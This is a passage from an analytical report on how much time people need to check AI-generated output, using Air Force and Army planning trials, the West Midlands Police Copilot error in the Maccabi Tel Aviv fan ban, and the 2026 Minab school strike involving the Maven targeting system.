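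Software could also test the plans before anyone reads them, but Corbett (2026) reports that current military command systems have no built-in simulation for trying out plans during live operations. Corbett's paper, *AGAMOTTO*, describes a US Army planning tool still in development. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) showed that software could generate and evaluate alternative plans fast enough to help during some ground battles, but left open how best to group them for the person deciding.

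### What does 97% viable mean?

DASH-3, which began in September 2025, produced the strongest evidence in favour of AI planning. Its problems were broader and included finding new bases for aircraft whose airfield had been damaged and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools generated courses of action in under a minute and that 97% of those from the best tool showed "viability and tactical validity". Staff typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard.

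Henley doesn't define what counted as a viable plan. The request to companies listed correctness and completeness among the things the Air Force would measure, and Ohlund said the tools accounted for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. A viable plan was therefore probably one that the available forces could carry out without a serious mistake, but this is an inference. Ashley Nguyen, a lieutenant who took part, said some of the AI output was "about 80% solutions" that gave staff a good starting point. If the judges counted those as viable, people still had to finish them.

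The Air Force judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Neither account identifies the judges, explains whether they knew which plans came from software, or reports how long the judging took. The published times are for generating plans. The trial shows that the best tool gave its users much better plans much sooner, but it doesn't show how soon a user could have known the plans were better.

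Ohlund also told Breaking Defense that the staff did so badly because the Air Force had deliberately given them unfamiliar problems, a one-hour limit and about 20 pages of new material. Under stress, they forgot or misremembered much of that material. Most had trained for air operations only, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. So the staff's 48% is a poor guide to how experienced planners perform on familiar work.

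The 97% is the highest score among several tools, and the Air Force hasn't published the others. A service that had to choose a tool before the trial might have chosen a worse one. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the written guidance so that its software could use them. The "under a minute" doesn't include this preparation, which somebody would have to repeat whenever new material arrived in a form the software couldn't read.

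The trial may also have missed the kind of error that Claude described after DASH-2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand, and Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus. A plan to use an infrared weapon under cloud might have passed as viable.

Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is large, and the staff and the software worked from the same briefing. Staff in real emergencies are also often overloaded and working in unfamiliar conditions. But, like the software engineer at the hackathon, staff who know too little about electronic warfare to write a good plan may also know too little to spot a bad one. The Air Force's judges presumably had more time and could call on more expertise than an operator in combat.

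### One sound plan or all of them?

A planner who needs only one sound plan can stop checking after finding it, so more reliable plans take less checking. If a share p of the plans are sound and their flaws are unrelated, the planner will check 1/p plans on average, which is 1.03 when 97% are sound and 2.08 when 48% are.

The next table shows illustrative total times, in minutes, to produce and check plans. It uses the DASH-3 figures and assumes that the AI tool takes one minute, that staff write enough plans in 19 minutes, and that checks are never wrong. It also includes an imaginary AI tool that is as fast as the real ones but no more reliable than the staff.

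| Time to check one plan | Staff, 48% viable, stop at first sound plan | AI, 48% viable, stop at first sound plan | AI, 97% viable, stop at first sound plan | AI, check all ten plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 23 | 5 | 3 | 21 |
| 5 min | 29 | 11 | 6 | 51 |
| 10 min | 40 | 22 | 11 | 101 |
| 20 min | 61 | 43 | 22 | 201 |

If each check takes five minutes, faster drafting saves 18 minutes and better reliability saves another five. But if the planner checks all ten plans, the work takes 22 minutes longer than it would without AI. A planner who can stop early would finish sooner with the 97% tool even if the staff's plans needed no check, as long as checking each AI plan took less than about 17 minutes.

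More reliable plans also need shorter checks. In Lijo's example with ten-hour errors, the best check lasts about 6 minutes for a plan with a 3% chance of error and about 21 minutes for one with a 52% chance. An error in an air strike would usually do far more harm, which would lengthen both checks by the same amount. The planner can safely use the shorter check only if the 97% reliability holds for the problem at hand, and the Air Force measured it on a single unclassified scenario.

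A planner who stops at the first sound plan may miss a better one. The best of n sound plans picked at random is, on average, better than n/(n + 1) of all sound plans, which is 50% for one plan, 75% for three and 91% for ten. With the 97% tool and a five-minute check, comparing three sound plans would take about 16 minutes and comparing ten about 52. A planner could therefore compare three AI plans in less time than the DASH-3 staff took to write theirs, but comparing seven more would take over half an hour longer and bring a smaller improvement.

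The experts in the Carnegie workshop expected AI advice to take up time because people would have to weigh it. Judging by these figures, that would be true for a commander who feels obliged to consider every option, perhaps because an inquiry might later ask why one was overlooked, but not for a planner who has a reliable tool and needs only one workable answer.

An early simulation shows why people might still want the longer list. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game played at George Mason University in December 2023, in which a US destroyer broke down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese ships blocked its rescue. A team of people played senior US security officials, and GPT-4 played the same officials in a parallel game. The people concentrated on a few pressing decisions, while GPT-4 gave a long list each turn, including plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and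 countering Chinese propaganda that the people hadn't considered. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them during the game.

GPT-4 also left some questions unanswered, and a planner who relied on its list would have had to notice what was missing. The game doesn't show whether the list would have sped up planning or slowed it down, because the human team played without it. China invaded in the game against GPT-4 and backed down in the game against the human team, but this doesn't show whose decisions were better. GPT-4 and the human team each played only once, and the people playing China overheard some of the human team's discussions.

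### What have the 2026 exercises added?

The most useful newer evidence gives the time for a whole piece of work, including whatever checking people did. In May 2026, the Air Force ran a larger trial called MASH, which linked three AI tools. One identified what could be done about a target, another matched weapons to it, and the last wrote the courses of action. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Adam Sochia, a captain who took part, said that a week earlier the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking (an order to deal with a particular target or event). With the tool, he said, they completed five or six in that time.

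That works out at about ten minutes per tasking. If the software took under a minute, as in DASH-3, people's own work took up most of the rest. The overall five- or six-fold gain is large, but far smaller than the 120-fold difference between 16 minutes and eight seconds in DASH-2. However, the evidence is one officer's estimate in an official press release, and the team had a week to practise. Henley doesn't report how many of the completed taskings were sound. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis was still under way and early trends strongly resembled the previous results.

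Small error rates also add up when tools are linked, as they did across the twelve claims on the flood page. If each step were right 97% of the time and nobody checked between steps, three steps would all be right about 91% of the time. All 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle management would be right only about 67% of the time.

Army exercises had similar results to MASH. The U.S. Army's *More than a buzzword* describes a one-day wargame at its staff college in which 32 students used an AI tool to test their plans. They completed nine turns, compared with about two in a normal day with dice. Each turn took about 20 minutes, including the time students spent reviewing a page and a half of output and sending corrections to the tool. The students clearly still saved time after review, but the account doesn't measure how many errors they caught. A Small Wars Journal article on another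 experiment at the college concluded that AI speeds up the early analysis, especially reading and writing, but that people still have to check whether the results are realistic.

A complete military order takes much longer to produce than a single course of action. Three officers from an Army brigade wrote for the Modern War Institute about using AI throughout their planning in a major training exercise. They produced three full orders in about 23 hours each, which they considered much faster than most brigades manage. No brigade did the same planning without AI for comparison, but the 23 hours show how much work remains after software generates options in seconds.

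The Air Force held another DASH trial in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software recorded how the work proceeded with and without the companies' tools and showed the results during the trial, while researchers analysed the operators' workload. Such records could show how long people spent checking, but Henley gives no times or viability figures. The Army tested its own planning tool, COA-GPT, in California the same month. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* says the aim is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but it gives no estimate of how long a soldier would then need to check the plan.

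## How did an invented football match get into a police report?

In October 2025, West Midlands Police wrote a report on the risks of a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, planned for 6 November in Birmingham. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United that never happened. The false information came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Unlike the planning trials, this case involved a real decision, and two official inquiries have published enough detail to show when someone could have caught the error.

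Sir Andy Cooke, who inspects police forces in England and Wales as chief inspector of constabulary, led one inquiry. He gave the Home Secretary his preliminary findings on 14 January, after 20 interviews and a review of about 200 documents, in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). The Home Affairs Committee, a group of MPs, ran the other inquiry and published its conclusions in February in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

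### From the search to the report

A safety advisory group is a local forum where the council, police, event organisers and others discuss how to keep an event safe. The council issues a football ground's safety certificate, and the group advises on any conditions. The government told the MPs that such groups "do not take binding decisions" (quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*, 2026). In Birmingham, the group relied mainly on what the police told it.

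British police run large operations with a gold commander, who sets the strategy, a silver commander, who turns it into a plan, and bronze commanders, who each handle one part. Craig Guildford, then chief constable, wrote in a letter to the committee that the force's intelligence manager had used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and had emailed the result, the false match, to the silver commander the same day (Guildford, 2026).

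| Date in 2025 | Event | Did it include the false match? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | The intelligence manager searches with Copilot, and the silver commander puts the result in the plan | Yes |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager briefs the first gold meeting | Yes |
| 7 October | Police brief the safety advisory group orally | No |
| 10 October | The gold commander writes to the group's chair | Not among the errors the inquiries found in the letter |
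| 16 October | Police brief the group again, and it advises allowing no away fans | No |
| 24 October | The group meets again with a written police report, dated 23 October | Yes |

The force at first planned to let Maccabi's fans attend. It changed its mind after a video call on 1 October with Dutch police, who had dealt with disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. On 9 October, the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for keeping the fans out, and the gold commander wrote the letter in reply.

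The advice of 16 October caused a public outcry, and the Prime Minister called it "the wrong decision". The chair then asked the police to set out in writing the information behind their risk assessment, and the silver commander wrote the report containing the false match.

### Did the false match lead to the ban?

The group gave its advice eight days before it received the report of 24 October, and Cooke found no mention of the match in the oral briefings. Many accounts nevertheless blame the AI error for the ban. The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, for example, put the error "behind" the decision. Even the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, wrote in August 2026 that the report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans".

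The false match could still have affected what happened next. The chair planned to use the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", so the group was going to reconsider its advice using a document that contained invented evidence. The fans stayed barred, but nothing published shows that the match influenced anyone at that meeting. The sentence Cooke quotes from the report gives only the opponent, the competition and the date, and doesn't allege any trouble.

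Police commanders had also known about the supposed match since September, well before they recommended a ban. It probably didn't persuade them to recommend one, because they kept planning to host the fans for weeks after hearing about it. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told MPs that the call with the Dutch police was the tipping point.

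The invented match came too late to cause the first advice, but other AI output may have contributed to it. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main police claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It concluded that some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October, which reached the chair before the ban, came from an AI search. The committee doesn't identify the AI-generated claims, so it's impossible to judge how much they mattered.

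### Eight errors

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report.

| What the police wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham, on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and the force's own records said about 2,000 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
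| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but not residential areas |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver, and some damage to other taxis |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group |
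| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke attributes only the West Ham match to AI. The figure of 5,000 officers has at least two other possible origins. Guildford called it a professional assumption about the whole operation, while the Dutch commanders recalled telling the force that 5,000 officers had policed an Israeli match in Paris. Nobody recorded the call, and the chief inspector who took notes turned them into an email eight days later and then threw them away, so Cooke could not establish what the Dutch had said.

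### Haste, bias or a skipped procedure?

Haste is a poor explanation for the invented match. The silver commander had at most a week to write the report, under heavy public pressure, but by then the match had been in the force's plans for 48 days. Anyone who handled those plans could have looked it up, and for most of that time the loss from delay in the earlier formulas was close to zero.

Cooke attributes the force's wider failure mainly to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. This bias can stop even honest people from checking. Someone who is sure that a group of fans is dangerous may think the chance of error in a new story about their violence is below Lijo's threshold, and so see no reason to check it. The same person may check a reassuring story carefully because it seems unlikely.

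Checking only the unwelcome claims would leave errors that mostly favour one side. Suppose an officer has ten claims that support a ban and ten that count against it, and one in ten of each kind is wrong. If the officer accepts the first ten without checking and gives each of the others the 12-minute check from Lijo's example, the remaining errors will favour the ban by about 12 to 1.

All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder seem worse or the fans more dangerous. If the errors were careless, independent and equally likely to go either way, all seven would go the same way only about one time in 64. They were not really independent, since four of them describe the same 500–600 fans. But the canal story is hard to put down to chance, because the police report described Maccabi supporters as the attackers when the official Dutch reports had described a Maccabi supporter as the victim.

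The force also gathered its evidence unevenly. It spoke to police in the Netherlands but apparently not in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently, and it consulted Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban. In early September, it received intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves against the visiting fans, but its evidence to the group focused heavily on the danger from the fans. When a report by Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, came up at a community meeting, police recorded doubts about its accuracy. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara, the gold commander from 17 October, couldn't tell MPs why they had recorded those doubts.

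Bias is a weaker explanation for the false match. At the hearing on 6 January, the committee's chair suggested to Guildford that his staff had looked for reasons to justify the ban. O'Hara replied that the force had been expecting to host the fans when it made the search, and the dates support his account. A bland statement about when a club last played also did little to help the case for a ban.

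A skipped procedure better explains this error. Officers told the MPs that information becomes intelligence only after someone has assessed it and looked for corroboration. Cooke found that some of the report's material had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the intelligence bronze commander did not help prepare the report. The force therefore relied on some material it had not validated. The use of Copilot also appears to have been unauthorised.

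Sending the report to the intelligence staff might not have been enough, because the false match had come from the intelligence manager. A reviewer who saw that the match came from a colleague in intelligence and had already been through a gold meeting might well have assumed that somebody had checked it. The reviewer would also have needed to know its original source. A source note reading "Copilot, 5 September, not confirmed" would have been a reason to look the match up, whereas one reading "silver plan" would have made it seem reliable.

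The safety advisory group could have been a second check, but it depended on the police force whose evidence it was supposed to examine. The chair asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", but the Home Affairs Committee found that members did not challenge the police enough, even though the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. Asking for more justification after the decision gave the police a chance to harden their case.

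Political pressure may also have influenced the ban. Cooke found no sign of antisemitism or political interference in the actions of individual officers. But the committee said it could not rule out political influence on the group, whose members included councillors who had campaigned against the match. Neither finding explains how the West Ham match got into the report.

### What would a check have cost?

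Checking the match against either club's published results for 9 November 2023 would have taken a minute or two. If a check takes two minutes and an error would waste ten hours of work, checking saves time on average whenever the chance of error is above one in 300. Search tools make errors far more often than that, as the tests described earlier show.

The staff also had a clue that something was wrong. Before searching the web, they had looked in the national football intelligence system and found no record of Maccabi in the UK. Roberts said Maccabi had played in the country but the system held no reports of incidents. Guildford thought the information was missing because the teams had not played for so long. But Copilot's answer did not fit that explanation, because a match in November 2023 would have been less than two years old. Paul Kohler, an MP, asked why staff hadn't taken the empty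 result as their answer.

According to Guildford, the force's dedicated football officer searched Google for the same fact that the intelligence manager looked up with Copilot. It's unclear what Google returned, but comparing the two answers and opening any page that supported them would have taken very little time.

Checking the claims about Amsterdam would have taken longer, but it would have mattered more because the ban depended on them. An officer could have checked the claims about flags, taxis, the canal and injured officers against the official Dutch reports, which the force had already used in its planning. The force's own records contradicted the figure of 5,000 officers. Someone could have sent the draft wording of the remaining two claims to the Dutch commanders and asked whether it was right. All this might have taken a few hours, plus the wait for a reply.

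The force had time to check its claims. The Sunday Times put some of them to the Dutch police in November, who did not recognise them. Guildford told MPs that his force had never gone back to Amsterdam to check the 5,000 figure. An officer with only ten minutes should have spent them on the official Dutch reports rather than the West Ham match, even though the match became the most famous error in the report.

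### What happened next

The force then gave Parliament information about the match without checking that either. On 1 December, Guildford told MPs that the error came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search, The JC reported. On 6 January, he told them "We do not use AI" and said an officer had found the match through Google. O'Hara also said nobody had used AI.

Guildford says he learned about Copilot on 9 January, and three days later he wrote to the Home Affairs Committee to correct his evidence. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it. But other people in the force had known about the AI search by 6 January, and he had had five weeks since the MPs first asked. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

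After Cooke's letter, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Guildford. He retired two days later, on 16 January, blaming a "political and media frenzy" (The Independent, *Ex-West Midlands Police chief could still face conduct probe despite retirement*). The IOPC opened an investigation on 19 January and said it would look at how the police had obtained their information and what checks they had (The Independent, *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*). The same day, the force referred a senior officer and a staff member to the IOPC over the use of AI (Storey, *Police chief referred to watchdog days after retiring over Maccabi ban scandal*).

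On 26 August, the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It saw signs of possible gross misconduct by Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member. It is examining whether Guildford failed to ensure the report was properly scrutinised, and whether the officer who led the writing failed to make sure it was accurate. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing afterwards to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC stressed that disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

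The inspectorate published its final report in September, under a new chief inspector, Michelle Skeer. The report calls for a government review and makes 36 further recommendations, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). One is that chief constables should have robust quality checks for any intelligence or risk assessment produced with AI. West Midlands Police had already barred staff from using AI in similar intelligence work. The ban should prevent Copilot from inventing another match, but it won't stop officers from overstating what a foreign police force told them.

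Changes to the advisory groups have been slower. In its April 2026 response, the government agreed that members should be chosen for their expertise, but declined for now to create a formal way to refer contentious cases upwards. In May, *Safety Advisory Groups (SAGs) update* (Crabb, 2026) listed an escalation process among the changes in new national guidance planned for September. In their September report, the inspectors called for the guidance to be revised by the end of the year to require members to declare when they have used AI and to have a person verify anything it generates.

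## What did the Minab school strike show about checking at speed?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US military intelligence database still listed it as a military site. Unlike the football match that an AI assistant invented in the Birmingham case, the false information in Minab was an old record that nobody had corrected. It went through a targeting process in which software did in minutes what had once taken staff hours.

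### Where the evidence comes from

The most detailed account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. They asked for anonymity and said they could share only some of what they knew.

The Pentagon has not published that inquiry. It began in March under a general from outside US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the attack, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review related to the strike (The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the main report had been nearly complete for months.

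In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the midterms at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release, but Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* shows negotiators had not agreed on a final bill by early December. The Pentagon had apparently still not released anything by then.

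Most of what the public knows about how the school became a target therefore comes from unnamed people. Some of them may prefer to blame the software, another department or their political superiors.

The evidence about the strike itself is firmer, although the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. ProPublica reported that the research group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and that no party to the war other than the US is known to have Tomahawks. A UN fact-finding mission found seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base, with direct hits on the centre of the school. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026).

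The death toll is less certain. The mission counted at least 156 dead, while Iranian state media reported 168. A journalist quoted by Fox News objected in March that all the figures came from Iranian government sources.

If the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, the mistake was in choosing that building, and somebody could have found it before the launch by checking what the building was.

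### How the old record survived

The school could be identified from available information. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) reports that Reuters later found the school by scanning Iranian business listings.

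At least one US analyst noticed the changes to the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that had no connection to the main intelligence database. That database, which informs targeting, still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The analyst had therefore done part of the check seven years before the strike, but the result never reached the people who needed it. The published accounts do not explain whose job it was to transfer such notes.

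The images used for targeting may also have been old. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that officials relied on satellite pictures about seven years old, which did not show the school. But judging by the commercial images, pictures from about 2019 should show the walls and the pitch. The pictures may have been somewhat older than reported, or the changes may have been visible but people who expected a naval facility didn't recognise a school.

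A newer photograph would solve the first problem, but for the second, someone would also have to ask what had changed. Albergotti's sources describe something closer to the second. They say officials missed subtle changes in the images, and that reviewers who did not compare new pictures with old ones had little reason to doubt the record.

Before the war, staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. Maven, made by the company Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources and lets military staff plan strikes in one program. The site was then among the targets recommended for the first day. It's unclear how much the software's ranking contributed, because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was already high on Centcom's list.

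*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives a further reason for the strike. It says the mission found that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not verified it properly. The officials cited by Bloomberg do not mention a commander. Both accounts could be true, since a report about a commander could have made the site more urgent while the old record did not show the school. But confirming that the commander was somewhere in the compound would not have shown who used each building.

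### A thousand targets in a day

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack. US and Israeli strikes on Iran began at 9.45 that Saturday morning, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later (Amnesty International, 2026). Saturday is a school day in Iran. Within 24 hours, the attack had hit more than 1,000 targets.

The first day in Iran had nearly twelve times as many targets as an earlier Centcom operation that used Maven. In that operation, on one night in February 2024, the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Centcom's chief technology officer said afterwards that machine learning had helped identify them, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm.

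Officials told Bloomberg that preparing a list of proposed targets, including judging how well each one serves the operation's aims, used to take staff hours. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. As in the Air Force planning trials, the published figure is for producing the list, and nobody has said how long people spent checking it. A person who spends hours preparing a list has more chances to notice an odd entry, even though preparing a list is a different job from verifying it.

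At this volume, even a small error rate produces several wrong targets. If one entry in 200 were out of date, a list of 1,000 would contain about five. Nobody has published the actual error rate.

### Ten people or one

The Pentagon had specialists whose work included finding such errors. The Biden administration expanded its civilian-harm teams after a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians. The teams worked with commanders on planning and helped to list places not to strike, including schools, and to check that targets were military sites, according to an NPR report from The Public's Radio.

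Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the staff fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20, and that Centcom's team went from ten people to one. No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

By a rough calculation, the cut could leave too few specialists to check a list this long before a strike. If a specialist needs ten minutes per target to look at a recent image and search for the place by name, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours. According to Albergotti, reviewers normally take another look at targets chosen in advance during the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Ten specialists could just about finish in that time, working about 17 hours each, but one would need about a week of nonstop work.

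The officials said commanders had also decided not to involve the specialists in planning and operations, so even a full team might not have seen the site. The rules did not require review by the specialists, although it had become routine. They might also have missed the school, since they too might have started from the old record. But they were the reviewers whose job was to ask whether civilians were there.

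### Who was supposed to notice?

Several people or systems could have caught the error.

| Possible check | What it could have used | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the main database | The analyst's note from 2019 | The note stayed in a separate system |
| Legal review of the target list | The site's description | A known school would have come off the list, but the record described a military facility |
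| Final review before the strike | New walls and a separate entrance | It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images |
| Civilian-harm specialists | Maps of civilian life around the target | Nobody from a team reviewed the site |
| Maven | Old or conflicting intelligence | Some staff expected a warning, but Palantir says finding such faults is not its responsibility |

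The number of checks may have made the process seem more reliable than it was, because reviewers who trust the same record tend to miss the same errors. Maven comes between the first intelligence reports and the later reviews, so those reviewers probably saw much the same description of the site.

The officials said some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. They didn't know why the staff expected this. People in the experiments on reliance accepted wrong advice shown on a screen, whereas some people at Centcom seem to have treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the data was sound.

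Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

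Palantir's position is compatible with what the officials said. The company may never have promised to look for stale data, and staff may have believed that the software did. Each side could then have thought the other was doing the check. Palantir employs people at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so someone who knew its limits may have been nearby. No published account shows that anyone asked about them.

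### Were people or AI to blame?

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for missing the school or failing to record it where it mattered. They say the compound was probably on a target list that the US had built up over decades, long before the current software existed. They also say the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed sites it already knows about, like the Minab compound.

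Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would be unlikely to make such a mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. A closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. The argument is plausible, but someone has to tell the AI to check. Military staff could already use software to compare satellite images in fine detail, but they commonly sent it only the targets that a human reviewer had flagged as odd. The software would therefore not check a target that nobody had questioned, even if a comparison might have revealed a problem.

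The officials in the Pentagon inquiry blame overreliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence, rushed planning and the loss of civilian-harm staff. They describe an accumulation of small decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. Their account deserves somewhat more weight than that of Albergotti's sources, who spoke in March, when the inquiry had barely begun. In both accounts, the error started in human intelligence work. They differ mainly over whether Maven made people less likely to find it.

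Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Albergotti that there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Another retired general, David Petraeus, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision to strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but a commander's approval adds a check only if the commander has the time and information to question how the target is described. Otherwise, a commander who is told that a building is a naval facility will decide whether to strike it on that assumption.

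The evidence suggests that an error in the data survived because people had little time to check it and because it was unclear who was responsible for doing so. No published account shows that an AI model invented the target or described the school as a base. According to Albergotti, Maven uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents, but nothing made public connects one to this error.

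### The legal duty to verify

The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The UN mission found that the US had failed to do this in Minab and that the failure "went beyond negligence". In its view, the US knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

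The mission's report is not legally binding, and the US government rejects it. A White House spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

The mission's evidence is stronger on what happened in Minab than on what US planners knew. Its investigators studied satellite images, videos and weapon fragments, and interviewed 73 people for the whole report, which also covers Iran's crackdown on protesters. They apparently did not see the US targeting files. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission relying on civil society organisations for the view that outdated intelligence and poor verification were the most likely explanation. The finding of recklessness is therefore an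 inference about the planners. The Pentagon's report could strengthen or weaken it by showing whether anyone had raised doubts about the list.

*Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, explains why the attacker's state of mind matters. A strike on a school is a war crime if the attacker wilfully aimed at civilians or a civilian building, or launched an attack that was not properly directed at a military target. The institute concluded from early investigations that the missiles hit the school directly, in an attack based on outdated intelligence and an apparent failure to verify. An honest and reasonable mistake would be different, so the legal question depends heavily on how reasonable it was to trust the record.

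How much checking is "feasible" depends partly on the time available. A crew under fire can check very little, but in Minab the US had chosen the date and the number of targets itself. If an attacker could excuse missing checks because its own target list was long, the duty to verify would shrink whenever software made longer lists possible.

Commanders wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and spreading the attack over several days would have defeated that purpose. That explains the speed of the whole operation, but delaying the strike on a single building may have mattered far less. Planners could have left a building off the first day's list until somebody had confirmed what it was. If they believed a senior commander was there, waiting would have seemed riskier, but confirming that belief would also have been more important.

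Some legal experts attribute the strike to a wider decline in safeguards. Oona Hathaway, a professor of international law at Yale, told NPR that civilian protection "has been deprioritized" at every level. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that if the strike resulted from outdated information or reduced oversight, the military's safeguards had failed. It called on Congress to examine how the military distinguishes civilians from combatants, including the role of AI, and said nobody should choose targets solely on a machine's recommendation.

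The officials' account supports this structural explanation better than it supports blaming a single analyst or commander. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note had seen the changes, and the reviewers in 2026 may each have roughly followed the procedure. But the explanation doesn't excuse everyone, because particular people decided to cut the teams, leave them out of the planning and set the pace.

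### Could the same error have happened without AI?

The error in the record could have happened without AI, and people have made similar mistakes while watching a target directly. Before the Kabul strike in 2021, US personnel followed a man on live video and mistook him for an attacker. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that they saw a computer bag, which seemed to fit an attack because a bomber had used one to carry explosives days earlier. At least one child was visible two minutes before the launch, but the operators didn't notice.

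Sami Said, the Air Force general who investigated, said the child was not "100 percent obvious" even to people who reviewed the footage afterwards. He said his team found the child because they had "the benefit of time". The investigation recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias and a review of how crews check for civilians before a strike.

The Kabul operators had about eight hours to judge a moving target. The Minab school had stood in the same place for years, and its walls and entrances had not changed for much of that time. Lack of time in the final days explains why nobody caught the database error then, but not why the database was still wrong when those days began.

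AI's most likely contribution was to increase the number of targets. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, an essay on Maven's history, describes how an Army corps began testing the system in 2020 to see whether a small team could match the targeting capacity of a full theatre operation. If a small team can do that, fewer people look at each target. Without Maven, Centcom would have needed more staff, more time or a shorter target list. With more staff or time, someone would have had a better chance of recognising the school.

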